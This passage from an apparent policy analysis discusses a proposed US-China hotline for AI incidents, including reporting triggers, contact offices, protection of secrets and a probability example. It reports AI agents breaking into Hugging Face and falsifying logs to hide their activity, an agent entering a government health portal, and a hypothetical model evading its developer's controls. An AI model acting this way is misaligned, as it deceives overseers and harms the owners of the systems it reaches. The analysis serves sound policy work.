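The two governments then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. The two suggestions differ on some incidents, such as unauthorised access that causes no serious harm.

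| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Met | Depends on the damage |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal (2026) | Not met, because the portal is in a third country | Depends on the damage |
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital (hypothetical) | Met | Met |
| A model evades its developer's controls but reaches nothing outside the laboratory (hypothetical) | Not met | Not met |

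Triolo's trigger would give an earlier warning, since an agent has to get into a hospital's network before it can shut the hospital down. It would also produce many more reports, including some about harmless intrusions. Chan's trigger would reserve the channel for emergencies, but the first call might come after patients had died.

Neither would cover the last case in the table, which matters most for arms control. A model that defeats its developer's safeguards in a sealed laboratory has harmed nobody, yet it may be the best available evidence that both countries' methods are failing. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, however, counts accidents and unexpected behaviour during research as one of two kinds of incident, the other being deliberate attacks using AI. A government would never announce its own attack, so in those cases the channel could carry only questions and denials. These may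 still be useful if a third party is trying to provoke a conflict between the two countries.

Nuclear power offers a partial model. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on a convention that requires a government to notify others of any accident whose radiation may cross its borders and affect their safety. The United States and China both belong to it. Radiation can be measured from abroad, and Sweden detected the Chernobyl fallout before Moscow admitted anything. AI accidents are harder to confirm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and a government relying on such logs could send a false report in good faith.

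#### The contact point

Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson wanted any incident that involved nuclear command or similarly critical systems to reach the two leaders quickly. A sensible arrangement might therefore have technical staff on duty to handle ordinary intrusions, with a short list of events that they must report to a senior official at any hour.

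The separation of the two industries makes it harder to choose which American office should be China's contact. The American institute that evaluates advanced models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. A Chinese engineer describing an accident in useful detail might have to reveal which processors the model was running on, and those could have been smuggled. Beijing would therefore have reason to prefer a contact at the State Department or the White House, where staff would be less able to understand the technical details.

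A hotline also works only if both governments answer it. Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, which illustrates Weisiger's point about unanswered hotlines.

#### Protecting secrets

A full account of an incident would describe how the model escaped, which weakness it exploited and what its developer's defences missed, all of which would be useful to a rival's intelligence service. Triolo expected the channel to remain useful in tense periods, but thought its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

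The first warning about an AI incident can leave out most details about the model. A hospital under attack needs to know that the attacker is an AI agent acting without orders, which addresses the attack is coming from and how to block it. It does not need the model's name or design. Governments could save those details for a later discussion among specialists, or never share them. An incident channel is easier to accept than an inspection partly because the reporting country decides what to disclose.

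#### What a call is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a channel might help in a crisis. Suppose an attack from American servers shuts down part of China's power grid, and Beijing thinks it is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Beijing believes Washington would call to explain after 80% of accidental attacks, but would also call and falsely claim an accident after 20% of deliberate ones. Out of 100 such attacks, Washington would then call after 40 accidental and 10 deliberate ones, so a call raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If no call comes, the probability falls to 20%.

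Once a channel exists, silence therefore makes an incident look more deliberate. That is dangerous if American officials are silent only because the developer has not yet noticed what its agents did. Suppose companies are so slow that Washington would call in time after only 40% of accidents, and Beijing knows this. A call then raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident was accidental to only 67%, and silence lowers it to 43%. Slow reporting therefore reduces both the benefit of a call and the harm done by silence. Stronger domestic reporting rules would make the hotline more valuable without any further agreement between the two governments. Building the hotline before adopting those rules would be risky, because Beijing might expect calls that Washington was unable to make.

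### The talks and the controls on one calendar

Washington made most of these commitments within weeks of a new restriction on Chinese technology.

| Understanding | Nearest American restriction | Timing of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | Tighter chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 15 days earlier |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars, 14 May 2024 | Same day |
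| Lima, 16 November 2024 | New controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, 2 December 2024 | 16 days later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Guidance on overseas units of Chinese companies, May 2026 | Same month |
| Washington, late September 2026 | Rule on rented compute, 16 November 2026 | About seven weeks later |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The same rule | Three days earlier |

The separation of the two industries has not stopped the governments from making commitments of this kind. Washington restricts chips so often that the timing of the agreements cannot show that the controls helped produce them. All six understandings were unverified promises to talk or to keep humans in charge. Neither government has yet offered the other a limit on the capability of its AI, let alone kept one under inspection, so nobody knows whether such a limit could survive new chip restrictions. A country that tolerates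 a chip rule during talks about hotlines might react very differently if it were being asked to cap its training runs.

The rule on rented compute was the hardest test so far of whether contact could continue despite controls, because it was made public just before a summit in China and took effect on the day the leaders met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an analysis published two days later, notes that Beijing's account of the meeting left out chip controls. This is evidence against the view that controls make contact impossible, though Chinese developers had not yet lost much compute.

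Taiwan may be a greater threat to the talks than chips. The United States and China held a rare round of talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, shortly after the October chip rules, but China suspended them the following July, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump to do "the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. If China shut down an incident channel over Taiwan, the channel would be unavailable in the kind of crisis where a rogue agent could most easily be mistaken for an attack.

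More restrictions are likely. The same analysis reports that the administration is considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, and that China might get only older chips. He also said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump's remarks support that reading. So does Bessent's statement to CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

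### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in the dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

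His argument concerns anything that might affect who wins the race, and the record since 2023 fits it well. The two governments have accepted every step that does not affect the race. Shenzhen came after he spoke, but it is weak evidence against his argument, because the narrow version of the military commitment does not affect the race either. An exchange of real test results between officials would be harder to reconcile with his view, since knowing how a rival's model performs is useful to a competitor.

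A less optimistic view is that Beijing wants the talks themselves. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute at a Taiwanese university, thinks the summits have let China "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, China could welcome an AI dialogue for years while its chip industry grows, without agreeing to anything that would restrain it. However, Washington has not been asked to give anything up in return, and it has continued to tighten its controls during the talks. If China is gaining time, the dialogue is not the reason.

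A common vocabulary may be the next realistic step, and neither side would have to reveal a model to write one. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's state security ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. The incident channel cannot work without them. If American officials call an event a "loss of control" when a model ignores an instruction, and Chinese officials use the term only when nobody can shut the model down, they will disagree about whether one side has broken a promise to report losses of control. Shared terms would also expose the differences between their safety tests.

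Sam Bresnick of CSET also recommended starting small, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Other experts told VOA before Shenzhen that an exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would count as a success. The incidents of 2026 would give both sides plenty to discuss. American companies have already published a good deal about theirs, so Washington could begin with those cases and see whether Beijing shared any of its own.

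Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce and China's pause on its newest rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027. Domestic politics may also interfere. Trump's party did badly in the November midterm elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the changed mood in Washington among the threats to the détente. If the leaders want to strengthen what they have agreed, the easiest improvement would be to add a few written sentences naming the military decisions that need human involvement and the incidents that require a call.
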